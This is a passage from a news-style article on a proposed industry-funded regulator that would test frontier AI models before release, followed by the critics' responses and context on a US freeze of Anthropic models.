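He would base the AI body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The industry pays for it, and a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI body would test the most capable models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Laboratories would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, companies could deploy a model in the United States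 only if it passed. If the dangers grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

Most members of its board would be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. The rest would represent industry, government and open-source developers. The independent members could outvote the others, unlike those on the 3-3-3 board.

The proposal is hard to reconcile with "Safety isn't about governance structures", but Hassabis could reply that his earlier difficulty was in writing a private deal that would bind one owner for ten years, whereas a regulator can revise its rules. He wants this one to update its tests regularly as models improve. It would also cover every frontier laboratory, whatever its country and whether its models were open or closed. Researchers who disliked a decision to wait could therefore not escape it by moving to a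 competitor in the same market, as they could have under the founders' plan.

The idea had become more attractive to the industry after the US government used an export-control order in June to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call". He said that the other leading laboratories agreed with the general direction and that he was hearing "very positive" noises from the Trump administration. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a stronger agency, more like the aviation regulator, that could block unsafe models.

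Critics thought Hassabis had asked for too little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk that AI will destroy humanity, complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do if the body found a model dangerous. Others pointed out that a company might avoid the tests by using a model only internally, for instance to build its successor. This gap is serious because a laboratory could take some of its riskiest steps before releasing anything. The body might also become too friendly with the companies that funded it.

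Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026. Even if it had existed that spring, it would not have settled the dispute over the Pentagon. It would test whether models were safe to release, and it would answer to the US government, which was also the customer for the military work that DeepMind's employees opposed.
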